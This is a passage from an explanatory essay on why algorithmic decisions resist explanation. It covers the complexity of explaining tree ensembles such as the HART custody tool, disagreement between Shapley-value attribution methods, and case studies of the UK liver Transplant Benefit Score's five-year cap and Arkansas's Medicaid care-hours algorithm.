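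Using fewer trees helps. To answer a question about three trees with 100 leaves each, a program can go through all million ways of choosing one leaf per tree, discarding those that no single applicant could reach. Ten such trees have 10²⁰ combinations. For any fixed number of trees, this kind of search can answer four of the five questions that Bassan and colleagues study, and it does so in polynomial time. The fifth, finding the smallest sufficient reason, is hard even for one tree. (Their list also includes a form of feature attribution, which divides the credit for one output among the inputs.) They advise practitioners who need explanations to favor a few deep trees over many shallow ones.

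Combining even two linear models can make explanation questions too hard to compute. Suppose two scorecards assign identical points, but one accepts totals of at least 5,000,000 and the other accepts totals of at most 5,000,000. An applicant who needs both votes must score exactly 5,000,000. Deciding whether any combination of points adds up to a given target is a classic NP-complete problem called subset sum. Yet each card is easy to understand on its own, and a person could check any single applicant against both in a minute. As with counting, the difficulty depends on points with many digits, so two cards with small whole-number points would remain manageable.

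Durham Constabulary, a police force in the north of England, launched the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) in May 2017 to support custody decisions about people it had arrested. According to Scantamburlo and colleagues, the tool forecasts whether a person will commit a serious offence, a lesser offence or no offence over the next two years. It learned from 104,000 custody events and uses 34 features, mostly about age and criminal history. HART is a large ensemble of 509 decision trees, and the forecast with the most votes wins. The trees contain nearly 4.5 million decision points in total, and Scantamburlo and colleagues conclude that no person could feasibly search them for an explanation.

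A computer can trace one forecast without anyone having to read all 4.5 million decision points, because a suspect's record follows only one path through each of the 509 trees. Printing those paths would show how each tree voted, but not which facts about him were enough to make him "high risk" whatever else was in his record, because that depends on how the trees would have voted on other records. If the decision points are spread evenly, each tree has almost 9,000 leaves, and the number of ways to choose one leaf from every tree has about 2,000 digits. Checking every combination works for three trees but not for this many. Still, many of the combinations are impossible and a clever program could skip most of the rest, so the size of the number doesn't prove that the question is infeasible for this forest.

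### What the results assume

The classifications in the table are theorems, but concluding from "NP-complete" that no fast method exists also requires assuming that P and NP are different, which most specialists believe and nobody has proved. The coNP-complete and #P-complete entries depend on the same assumption, since a fast method for any of those problems would also give one for every problem in NP. If P and NP were equal, the four questions would lose most of their difficulty, at least in theory.

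None of the hardness results above depends on the exponential time hypothesis, which AI systems refuted in October 2026, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. But the refutation means that some explanation questions may have methods far faster than trying every case, though still slower than any polynomial-time method. Rule sets with three conditions per rule are an obvious candidate, because checking whether such rules catch everybody amounts to checking whether a formula made of three-part clauses is impossible to satisfy. The hypothesis was about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether such a formula can be satisfied.

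Some of the 2025 results rest on a separate conjecture from parameterized complexity, the study of how one number, such as the number of trees or the length of the reason, affects computing time. A standard example is finding k people in a large network who all know one another. Trying every group of k among n people takes roughly nᵏ steps, and the conjecture is that no method can keep k out of the exponent of n. Problems at least this hard are called W[1]-hard. Bassan and colleagues show that explanation questions about voting trees are W[1]-hard when k is the number of trees, and Ordyniak and colleagues show the same for finding the smallest sufficient reason in a single tree when k is the reason's length. The exponential time hypothesis would have implied the conjecture, so the refutation of the hypothesis removes one argument for the conjecture, which is still open.

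### Worst cases and ordinary ones

These results concern worst cases. If P and NP differ, no method is fast on every tree or every network, but a particular bank's model may still be easy to explain. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for a finer analysis of what makes models hard in practice. Engineers routinely solve NP-complete problems with SAT solvers, programs that search for inputs that make a logical formula true and can often handle very large formulas. Researchers have translated explanation questions about forests into such formulas, and Izza and colleagues have done the same for finding the smallest reason in a single tree.

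This is a good objection to the claim that complex models can't be explained. When a solver finishes, its answer is correct, and the theorems don't change that. But the fast run times in the tree experiments are for finding irreducible reasons, which is easy anyway, so they don't show that solvers can handle the hard problem. An agency that must give a reason to everyone it refuses also needs the solver to finish every time, including on the unusual cases that people are most likely to dispute. It can find out how often the solver finishes only by testing it on its own model.

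A person can't do much with a reason that has thirty parts, so a supervisor may only want to know whether a reason with at most five parts exists. With 34 yes-or-no features, there are about 330,000 sets of five or fewer, and a computer can check them all quickly for a single tree. With 1,000 features there are more than eight trillion, and the W[1]-hardness result suggests that no method avoids this kind of growth entirely. For a forest, even checking one proposed set can be hard.

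Small changes take much less computation to test. Ordyniak and colleagues point out that for any model that runs quickly, a program can flip every group of up to k features and rerun the model. This is practical for trees, forests and neural networks as long as k is small. Finding the smallest change that reverses a decision is NP-complete for neural networks because that change may involve a great many features. An applicant could hardly act on a change that large.

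This could be used with HART. Two of its features come from the suspect's postcode, which raised the worry that the tool would treat people from heavily policed areas as more dangerous. Scantamburlo and colleagues report one defence, which was that no single feature, such as the postcode, can determine the whole forecast in a random forest. Proving that for every possible suspect would require answering one of the hard questions. For the man in the cell, a custody officer could have the program try every combination of the two features' values, about 25 for one and 28 for the other, in roughly 700 runs. If the forecast changed in any of them, the officer would know that where the man lived had made a difference.

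## Why simple explanations leave things out and correct ones disagree

The custody officer's 700 runs would give an exact answer to one narrow question about one man. But the officer might also want a one-page account of how HART works in general. The forest's 4.5 million decision points can't fit on one page, so the account must leave something out unless the forest computes something much simpler than it appears to.

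### What a shorter program gets wrong

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes it. A function that approves everyone has very low complexity. A function that returns the result of a separate coin toss for each of a million inputs almost certainly needs a program about a million bits long. The programming language makes only a limited difference, because a program in one language can include a translator for another.

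*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) defines an explanation as a second function that approximates the model's outputs and is simple enough for people to interpret. Its complexity gap theorem holds that an explanation with clearly lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model must differ from it on at least one input. If the explanation matched the model on every input, its program would also compute the model, so the model's complexity would be no higher than the explanation's, which contradicts the assumption.

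Another theorem, the error-complexity trade-off, sets a minimum for the explanation's largest error. This minimum is one wrong answer for a yes-or-no decision, one point on some record for a score in whole points, and zero for a score that can take any value. The minimum is the same whether the model is slightly more complex than the explanation or a million times more complex.

These results follow almost directly from the definition of complexity, and they allow for simplifications that are hardly ever wrong. Suppose a bank uses the small scorecard that gives 3 points for a steady job and 2 for savings, but reverses the decision for 1,000 randomly chosen ten-digit account numbers. Storing the list takes about 25,000 bits, even with the best possible compression. The scorecard alone is far simpler than the bank's full rule and is wrong about only one possible account number in ten million.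 It would be an excellent general description of how the bank decides, but the 1,000 customers it gets wrong are the ones most likely to ask for an explanation.

Rao's definition also covers only explanations that can substitute for the model by giving an output for every input. Under the plain scorecard, an applicant might learn that her job and savings were enough for approval, whatever else was on the form. This explanation is short and correct, but it falls outside the theorem because it makes no prediction about applicants without a job.

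A local explanation only has to match the model near one case, so it is never harder to find than a global one of the same accuracy. For example, if a score changes by at most 3 points per year of age, making an applicant up to three years older or younger changes her score by at most 9 points. Her current score is therefore a local explanation in Rao's sense, accurate to within 9 points over that range. For a global explanation, Rao divides all possible inputs into a grid and stores a value for each cell. Ten features with ten bands each make ten billion cells.

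Rao concludes that the length of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of the neighbourhood's size. This is sound for small neighbourhoods, where one number is enough. For larger ones, the proof divides the neighbourhood into patches but doesn't count the bits needed to store a value for each patch. Even when one number is enough, an applicant told only that people like her score about 620 would hardly consider that an explanation of her score.

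Rao also derives a trilemma for regulators: no framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret and negligible explanation error. If "negligible" means no error on any input, this follows for models too complex for anyone to take in. Otherwise, the argument works only if the unavoidable error grows with the model's complexity, which the trade-off theorem doesn't show. For example, the bank could add a million more random exceptions, and the scorecard would still be right about 9,999 account numbers in 10,000. Rao also advises regulators who demand explanations to specify how much error is acceptable and what the explanations are for, and this advice doesn't depend on the trilemma.

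### Chess tables and staircases

Rao uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure the mental effort needed to understand a function, but a function can have low complexity and still take great effort to understand. A chess endgame table is an example. It lists every position with a given small set of pieces, along with the result of perfect play and the number of moves it takes. A program builds the table backwards, starting from all the positions in which one side is checkmated. It then repeatedly adds positions from which a player can force one already found, until there are no more to add. The rules of chess and this procedure fit into a short program, so the table has low Kolmogorov complexity however many positions it lists. By Rao's measure, the program is a simple, error-free explanation of the table.

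A chess endgame table doesn't help anyone follow the play. Tim Krabbé reports in *Rook handling* (2005), a page of his online chess diary, that researchers had found a position in which two rooks and a knight need 290 moves to beat two rooks. The previous record was a 243-move win with a rook and knight against two knights. Krabbé remarked that a grandmaster understands such moves no better than someone who learned chess yesterday. The table provides a true reason for each move, which is that no alternative wins faster, but a player can't use that reason to find the next move.

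People can sometimes find a summary that the program doesn't contain. ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales* describes how the young Peter Leko, later a challenger for the world championship, worked out a winning strategy in his head and then played it flawlessly against the computer. Nobody has proved that the 290-move win has no such summary, but the program being short is no reason to expect one.

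A model can also look much more complicated than the rule it computes. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, give the example of a decision tree that has to learn the boundary y = x. Each test in an ordinary tree compares one feature with a fixed number, so the tree has to build the diagonal as a staircase of small steps. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose monthly income exceeds their monthly outgoings, and records both in whole hundreds of euros from 1 to 100. A tree that gets every case right needs at least 199 leaves. Sheh and Monteath consider such a collection of rules no more informative to a person than the weights of a neural network.

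"Approve if income exceeds outgoings" is far shorter than the tree and never wrong. This is consistent with Rao's theorem, because the tree's function has low Kolmogorov complexity even though the tree is large. The size of a published model therefore doesn't show whether a short, exact explanation exists. There is also no general way to calculate whether one exists, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every function.

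### Two ways to divide the credit

Two explanations of a decision can disagree even when both are accurate and the decision process is as simple as copying one input. By contrast, Sheh and Monteath hold that, although infinitely many explanations fit any single decision, only one truly matches the system's own decision process. The clearest examples of such disagreement come from feature attribution, which divides credit among a model's inputs.

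Many attribution methods use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Members join one at a time, and each gets credit for the increase in earnings that follows. The Shapley value is a member's average credit over all possible orders of joining. To apply this to a model, we reveal the features one at a time and record how the expected output changes.

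In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) analyse a model with two yes-or-no features whose output is simply x1. In the data, x2 always equals x1, and both are 1 half the time. For example, x1 could be whether a bank's applicant has a job and x2 whether they have payslips, with the bank considering only the job. For an applicant with both, the output is 1. The average output is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two features.

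The result depends on what we assume about x1 when we know only that x2 is 1. If we condition on the data, x1 must be 1 too, so the expected output rises to 1 and we credit x2 with 0.5. If we break the correlation, we draw x1 from the whole population as if it were unrelated to x2, so the expected output stays at 0.5 and we credit x2 with nothing.

| Feature revealed first | Credit for x1 and x2, conditioned on the data | Credit for x1 and x2, correlation broken |
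|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| x2 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0 |
| **Average** | **0.25 and 0.25** | **0.5 and 0** |

Both answers are correct, but they measure different things. The split of 0.5 and 0 describes what the bank's program does with its inputs, since changing the payslip entry alone would have no effect. The equal split describes how informative each fact is about the outcome, since someone who knows only that the applicant has payslips can be sure of her approval.

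Janzing and colleagues accept only the version that breaks the correlation. They argue that an algorithm's inputs cause its output, so an input's contribution should depend on what happens when someone changes that input. They also point out that the developers of SHAP, a popular program for computing these values, justified it in terms of the conditional version but approximated that version with the correlation-breaking one. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes the correlation-breaking version as much simpler to estimate. Janzing and colleagues worried that other researchers would make the results worse by trying to improve the approximation.

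Breaking correlations has a drawback, because it means running the model on people who can't exist. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives the example of someone under 16 with a driving licence. The training data contained nobody like that, so the model's output for such a person may be more or less arbitrary, but it still affects the credit.

The conditional version has a different weakness because the credit it gives each feature depends on which features we choose to count. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) considers a sensitive feature and a harmless-looking one that is perfectly correlated with it. In the bank example, adding a third feature that always equals x1 would reduce each share from 0.25 to about 0.17, although the bank's program would not change. A lender could therefore make a sensitive feature look less important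 by recording the same information in several forms.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right version of the Shapley value depends on the purpose, and they tested this in two settings. They first trained a model on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. For each applicant, they ranked the features by each version of the Shapley value, then replaced as many as ten with their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. Following the correlation-breaking ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much more, because the conditional ranking gave credit to features the model didn't use.

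For the other test, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 because it also gave credit to genes that the model had not used but that were correlated with ones it had. That ranking would suit a biologist better, while a refused borrower would do better with the other. An auditor looking for discrimination may need both, since a model can favour men without using sex as an input.

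### Six methods and one prediction

Some attribution methods don't use Shapley values. LIME fits a small linear model to the outputs near one case. Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up these rates along a path from a baseline input, such as all zeros, to the case in question.

Even the SCHUFA score can make such methods disagree. A person who has lived at one address for twenty-five years gets all 94 points for it. A gradient method gives the address no credit, because another month there would add nothing. A method that compares her with a baseline person gives the address 94 points if that person has just moved, and none if that person is another long-term resident. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) warns that in neural networks, too, a relevant feature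 can look irrelevant with a different baseline.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

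The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One neural network predicted a risk score for American defendants from seven facts about each. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' rankings of these facts were negatively correlated for several defendants. On a network that sorts news stories by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words in the same position. The results for images depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole regions of a picture, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

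Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people, some of them from universities, to choose between conflicting explanations of the defendants' scores. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and about another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition is risky, because the explanation that looks wrong may reveal a fault in the model. The researchers report that 12 of 14 practitioners (86 per cent) either rely on personal rules of thumb or don't know how to resolve such conflicts in their own work, but so small a sample is weak evidence about the profession as a whole. The evidence that the methods disagree is much stronger.

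One proposed remedy is to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods one of the goals of training, so developers can decide how much disagreement to accept. This could help if the resulting models really are simpler. But two methods can agree and both mislead users about the question they have in mind, so agreement alone is not evidence that an explanation is right.

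### What the credit doesn't tell an applicant

A refused applicant who learns that her income contributed 20 points to her score may conclude that a higher income would raise it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this kind of inference is unreliable for a large family of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

The theorem covers methods with two properties that both seem desirable. A method is complete if the credits add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline (or its average output, if the baseline is a population). It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's credit depends only on that feature's own function.

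Suppose two models score applicants on income alone. Both give a score of 60 at an income of 50,000 euros and 40 at a baseline income of 20,000. Any complete method gives income 20 points of credit in both cases, because 60 − 40 = 20. But near 50,000 euros, the first model's score could be rising with income while the second's is falling. A small raise would then help an applicant under the first model and hurt her under the second, even though income gets the same credit in both.

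Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen at any input, for any feature and for any two kinds of behaviour nearby. We can keep a flexible model's behaviour around the applicant fixed and adjust the model far away from her until the credit takes any value we choose. A test that uses only the credit therefore can't guarantee better results than random guessing. Zero credit is just as ambiguous as positive credit. The researchers cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted near-zero Shapley values as showing that an eligibility criterion had no effect on a measure of patients' survival.

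The theorem applies only to classes of models that are flexible enough, such as neural networks. It does not cover linear models, whose behaviour the methods recover correctly. It is also a worst-case result, so the methods might work better on ordinary trained networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and checked whether attributions could predict the effect of moderate changes to a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did noticeably better than guessing on images.

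### Equally accurate models with different reasons

So far the disagreements have been about a single model. But training could often have produced many other models with the same accuracy, and these may use different features. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

In the job and payslip example, one bank's model uses only the job, another's uses only the payslips, and a third's averages the two. All three give the same output for everyone in the data. When the calculation breaks the correlation between the two entries, an applicant who has both gets credits of 0.5 for the job and 0 for the payslips under the first model, 0 and 0.5 under the second, and 0.25 each under the third. When it conditions on the data instead, both entries get 0.25 under all three models. The conditional credits are therefore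 stable, but they hide which entry a bank's model uses, which matters once someone applies with a job and no payslips.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) states this conflict as a theorem and gives a very short proof. Suppose two equally accurate models use the same two correlated features, but each relies more on a different one. A faithful ranking must order the features differently for each model, while a stable ranking must be the same for both. A ranking can therefore be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two features unranked, which makes it incomplete. (Completeness here means ranking every pair of features, not having credits add up.) The proof checker Lean has verified the argument.

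The training method can determine which model a developer gets. In their gene experiment, Chen and colleagues first used Lasso, which favours models with few features and tends to pick only some genes from a correlated group. They then used Elastic Net, which spreads the weight across the group, and even the correlation-breaking Shapley values divided the credit among the correlated genes. Similarly, a bank that retrains its model every month could start giving different reasons for the same refusals, even though its customers and the model's accuracy had not changed.

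How much this matters depends on what someone wants to explain. A refused applicant is asking about the model the bank used, and a faithful account of that model is still true when other models exist. But people easily go on to infer from "the model relied on payslips" that "payslips make a borrower reliable", and the existence of other models undermines that inference. The Rashomon effect also gives a lender some freedom to choose, from several equally accurate models, the one whose reasons will cause the fewest complaints.

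### Asking a narrower question

Much of the disagreement disappears once people say exactly what they are asking. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a conflict between two methods is informative only if they use the same baseline, handle missing features the same way and vary the inputs the same way. It proposes first checking that both methods explain the same output number and divide the input into the same features. A method that gives different rankings across runs with identical settings is unstable. But a gradient method and SHAP measure different things, so there is little reason to expect their results to match.

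Bilodeau and colleagues go further and recommend defining the task before querying the model directly. If an applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, the bank can change the income and run the model again. They calculate that for ten features of a model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90 per cent of the cases in which small changes matter, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method becomes impractical for questions about many features at once.

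Some questions also need a comparison that the model can't supply. When an applicant asks why her score is low, the bank must choose whose score to compare it with. Compared with the average applicant, she may lose most of her points because of a short work history. Compared with people who only just got a loan, the main difference may be four recent furniture orders. Both answers could be accurate, but the second would be more useful to her if she plans to apply again next month.

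## Knowing how a formula works and knowing why it is right

A refused applicant may already know which of her answers lowered her score and want to know why those answers should count against anyone. Attributions and sufficient reasons are almost no use for answering that question.

In *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues retell an old case in which a rule was easy to read but people had to know its history to judge it. A model that predicted complications from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients to intensive care, where they got better treatment.

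### Three questions about one coefficient

This model's formula lowers a patient's predicted risk if she has asthma. The formula shows that rule but not the reason for it, which is how hospitals treated earlier patients. Whether the output is justified depends on how someone uses it. The low number was an accurate forecast for asthmatics who would go to intensive care, but using it as grounds for keeping them out could have killed people. Someone noticed the problem before any hospital used the model.

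Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas draw a related distinction in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). Inscrutable rules are too complex for a person to follow. A person can follow a nonintuitive rule but can't see why the facts it uses should bear on the outcome. HART's 509 trees are inscrutable, while SCHUFA's 94 points for a long-held address are nonintuitive, at least to the person who asked what a flat had to do with anyone's finances.

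A shorter or clearer description helps with an inscrutable rule but not with a nonintuitive one, because the person already understands the description. She needs to know why the rule is the way it is. Selbst and Barocas argue that this means looking at how people developed the model, including what data they used and what they chose to predict.

They also point out that people tend to rely on intuition to move from describing a rule to justifying it. If the rule sounds reasonable, they treat it as justified. This worked for the asthma model, where the strange coefficient made people suspicious. But developers often use machine learning because it finds unexpected relationships, so a strange rule may be right. A rule can also sound reasonable on every line and still be wrong, which is more dangerous for a supervisor because nothing prompts her to investigate. Something close to this happened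 with donor livers in Britain.

### A liver for the patient who gains most

About 700 people in the UK were waiting for a liver in 2023, and 69 had died waiting the year before, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. Until 2018, each liver went first to a transplant centre in the donor's region, which usually offered it to the patient in greatest need. Doctors estimated need with UKELD, a short formula based on the blood levels of a few markers.

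On 20 March 2018 the National Health Service (NHS) replaced this with a national scheme for livers from donors who die of a brain injury, which make up about half of all donated livers. When a liver becomes available, a program calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each eligible adult on the ordinary waiting list. The patient with the highest score gets the offer. Children and the most urgent cases have separate, higher-priority lists.

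The score depends on two statistical models. One predicts how long the patient will live without a transplant, and the other predicts how long she will live with this particular liver. Both are linear regressions, which multiply their inputs by weights called coefficients and add up the results. The total determines how steeply a survival curve falls. This curve shows the share of similar patients still alive on each day. Adding up its daily values over five years gives the expected number of days alive in that period, which can't exceed 1,826. The score is the expected number of days with the transplant minus the expected number without it.

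Even careful explanations of the score differ slightly on what it measures. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes it as the difference between a person's chances of being alive in five years with and without a transplant. On that measure, someone who would certainly die next month without a transplant scores no higher than someone who would certainly die in four years. A measure that counts the days of life gained would score the first person higher.

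The original models used 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy in force since October 2025, lists 16 about the patient and six about the donor, including age, bilirubin, serum sodium and the donor's cause of death. Narayanan and colleagues call the regressions interpretable but say the system is too complex for doctors or patients to understand mentally. Both descriptions seem fair, since a doctor can judge whether one coefficient points in a sensible direction but can't rank hundreds of patients in her head.

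The general form of the rule was a deliberate choice. According to the British Liver Trust, the NHS considered giving each liver to the sickest patient, to the patient likely to live longest after the transplant, or to the patient whose life the transplant would extend the most. These goals would often lead to different choices of patient. A working group recommended the third in 2014, and it sounds like a sensible compromise between the other two.

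Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, had been on the list since July 2021. Narayanan and colleagues, summarizing a *Financial Times* investigation, report that when she tried to find out how the score worked, NHS staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She eventually found a web calculator that the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison and his team had built, and it showed her how strongly the algorithm favoured older patients.

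Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the inscrutability of algorithms is a myth, because a patient can learn how a system treats her without understanding its internals. That is true of Meredith's own score, and it is a good argument for giving patients calculators for their scores. But she couldn't learn from a calculator why being young should make a person benefit less from a new liver.

### Five years at most

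The score for years of life gained can favour an older patient over a younger one who would gain more, because it ignores everything after the fifth year. Suppose a man of 65 would live one year without a transplant and twelve with one, while a woman of 30 would live three years without and forty with one. He stands to gain 11 years and she stands to gain 37. The score counts a gain of four years for him (five minus one) and two for her (five minus three), so he gets the liver.

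The table shows the size of the effect in real patients, using data from the transplant unit in Edinburgh. It gives median predictions for two age groups among 1,808 people with chronic liver disease. Representative values replace any inputs missing from their records. The two groups were equally ill, with a median UKELD of 56 in each.

| Median prediction, in days | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
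|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Survival with a transplant, up to five years | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

The middle row hardly differs between the groups. About 85 per cent of patients survive five years after a transplant, so the expected survival within that period is roughly four and a half years for nearly everyone. The score is therefore close to a constant minus the patient's expected survival on the waiting list. In practice it ranks people mostly by need, although the main argument for replacing the old system was that the new one would also account for survival after the transplant. Someone reading the formula sees two models that appear equally important and can't tell that one barely affects the ranking, because that depends on what the patients are like.

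A model's target variable is the quantity it is built to predict. The NHS cared about how much life a transplant adds, but the models' target was survival within five years. The developers chose five years because they had no data for longer periods. Narayanan and colleagues consider this kind of mismatch a recurring flaw of predictive systems, since there is nearly always some obstacle to measuring what people care about.

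They also note that public information about the scheme highlights the list of inputs, and argue that the target often matters more for fairness. An auditor checking the list for discrimination, for example, would stop at "age" and perhaps recommend deleting it, but the list doesn't show whether age raises or lowers young patients' scores. It lowers them when the target is five years, and would very probably raise them if the target were a whole lifetime.

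Recognising this problem did not require access to the coefficients. In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group responding to the official consultation wrote: "Capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". The group added that young adults would have to compete with all other adults, and that the model gave no weight to the extra years lost when a younger person dies. It is unclear why the NHS went ahead anyway. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the developers may not have realised how severe the effect would be.

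Some descriptions overstate the effect. The Edinburgh figures are medians with a wide spread, and some younger patients did score highly, although Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that no one under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. Younger people also waited longer under the old system. BBC News reported in 2023 that patients aged 26 to 39 used to wait 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than those over 60, and that the gap between younger and older patients had since grown to 156 days. Still, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, quotes a finding that the predicted benefit was greater for older patients who were too well to qualify for the list than for many younger patients with very severe disease.

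Lengthening the period to a lifetime would not settle what is fair, either. Under such a score, relatively healthy 30-year-olds might keep getting livers ahead of 60-year-olds with weeks to live. Krishna Menon, then president of the British Transplantation Society, told BBC News that any adjustment in favour of one group will disadvantage another, which is true when the number of livers is fixed. Better data would improve estimates of how many years each patient would gain, but people would still have to decide whether years gained should determine who gets a liver.

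### How cancer appeared to lengthen life

The score had another fault, which nobody could have found by thinking about the target. In a letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) reported that the score predicted longer survival on the waiting list for patients with liver cancer than for otherwise similar patients without it.

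The data on patients with and without cancer came from different sources, so the developers fitted a separate set of regressions for each group. An invented and much simplified example shows how this can hide an absurd result. Suppose the model for patients without cancer predicts survival of 1,000 days on the waiting list, minus 20 for each point on a scale of liver damage. The model for patients with cancer predicts 1,300 days, minus 15 for each point of damage and minus 50 for each centimetre of tumour. Every coefficient has the right sign, since more damage and larger tumours both shorten life.

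For a patient with 20 points of damage, the first model predicts 600 days of survival. If she also has a two-centimetre tumour, the second predicts 900, as though the tumour had lengthened her life. She therefore seems less urgent, and her score falls. Neither model has a coefficient for cancer that a reader could find suspicious, because each dataset contains only patients with cancer or only patients without it. The absurd result is visible only when someone puts the same patient through both models.

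A careful reader might think of doing that with two short formulas, but the real score has many more inputs, and the size of the error could vary from patient to patient. Narayanan and colleagues say that the problem can only be detected by simulating a population of patients. In the pneumonia case, anyone could see the asthma coefficient in a single model, which is why the case became a textbook argument for interpretable models. The liver score also consisted of interpretable models, but that didn't help people find the error.

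Patients with cancer may well have lived longer on the waiting list on average. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that those in that dataset may have been younger or healthier in other respects. A comment under their article cites another letter to *The Lancet*, which defended the score on the grounds that young patients with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That might justify giving some of them lower priority, but not treating a tumour as a sign that a particular patient can safely wait.

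The error had serious consequences for patients with cancer, who rarely received livers through the score during the scheme's first three years, excluding the months when it was suspended because of the pandemic.

The finding by Attia and colleagues suggests that outsiders who can obtain a formula may discover things its developers missed, because they can run it on as many invented patients as they like. This is a strong reason to publish formulas, even those that nobody can understand by reading them. But it is a more modest conclusion than their letter's opening statement that transparent algorithms can be readily explained, so that patients and clinicians clearly understand the basis for decisions.

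### Fewer deaths, and a review

Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, defend the scheme by its results. Before the launch, its developers simulated allocating livers by need alone, by survival after transplant alone and by the combined score. When they compared deaths on the waiting list and years of life, the combined score performed best. In the scheme's first two years, significantly fewer people died on the waiting list than before, and patients lived longer after joining the list. Survival after transplant was no worse.

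This is serious evidence, and in a sense it matters more than any explanation. A patient who is alive because of the scheme has little reason to mind that its "benefit" score mostly measures need. But the NHS introduced the score at the same time as it switched from regional to national allocation. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that some of the improvement came from the switch, because very ill patients in poorly served regions could now receive livers from elsewhere. The total number of deaths also doesn't show whether the scheme treats particular groups fairly.

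The early gains did not hold in every year. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that in the comparison years before the scheme, between 10 and 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since the scheme began, the yearly figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent. This period includes the pandemic, so the worst years don't prove that the score stopped working.

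NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, updated the coefficients and survival curves on 4 October 2022 to correct the bias against patients with cancer, but left the five-year limit in place. In May 2023, after discussion in two committees, it set the coefficient for being in hospital to zero in the models for patients without cancer, although the statistical analysis had found that coefficient significant. The allocation policy still lists "inpatient status" among the inputs. Someone reading that list would assume that inpatient status counts for all patients, and even someone who saw the zero would need the committees' minutes to learn why it was set.

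A formal review of the whole scheme followed in 2025. PSC Support, a charity for people with a liver disease that often begins in early adulthood, discussed the draft report in its response, *NLOS*. The reviewers recommended a simpler score based on need, which would add measures such as quality of life and would not include age as an unadjusted variable. They also proposed an appeals process and a tool for calculating scores. The charity welcomed these proposals but complained that some changes agreed earlier had still not been made after more than five years.

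Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the *Lancet* letter, would lead the implementation with the statistician Lisa Mumford. By then, statisticians were studying what effect the recommendations would have. In July 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant's web page *National Liver Offering Scheme* still described the Transplant Benefit Score as the scheme's scoring system.

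So the official process took about ten years to catch up with the objection patients raised in 2015, which was always about what the models predicted. If the NHS had explained every coefficient to every patient on the list, a 31-year-old would have known exactly how her age lowered her score, but the score would have been just as questionable.

### Eleven hours a week in Arkansas

The liver program at least did what its designers had specified, but in Arkansas, a care program's software departed from the rule it was supposed to follow.

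Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for aides who help frail or disabled people at home. Arkansas nurses used to decide how many hours of help each person needed. In January 2016 the state began using an algorithm instead. A nurse still assesses each person, but software uses about 60 items from the assessment to sort the person into a group, which determines the hours. The algorithm fills about 20 printed pages.

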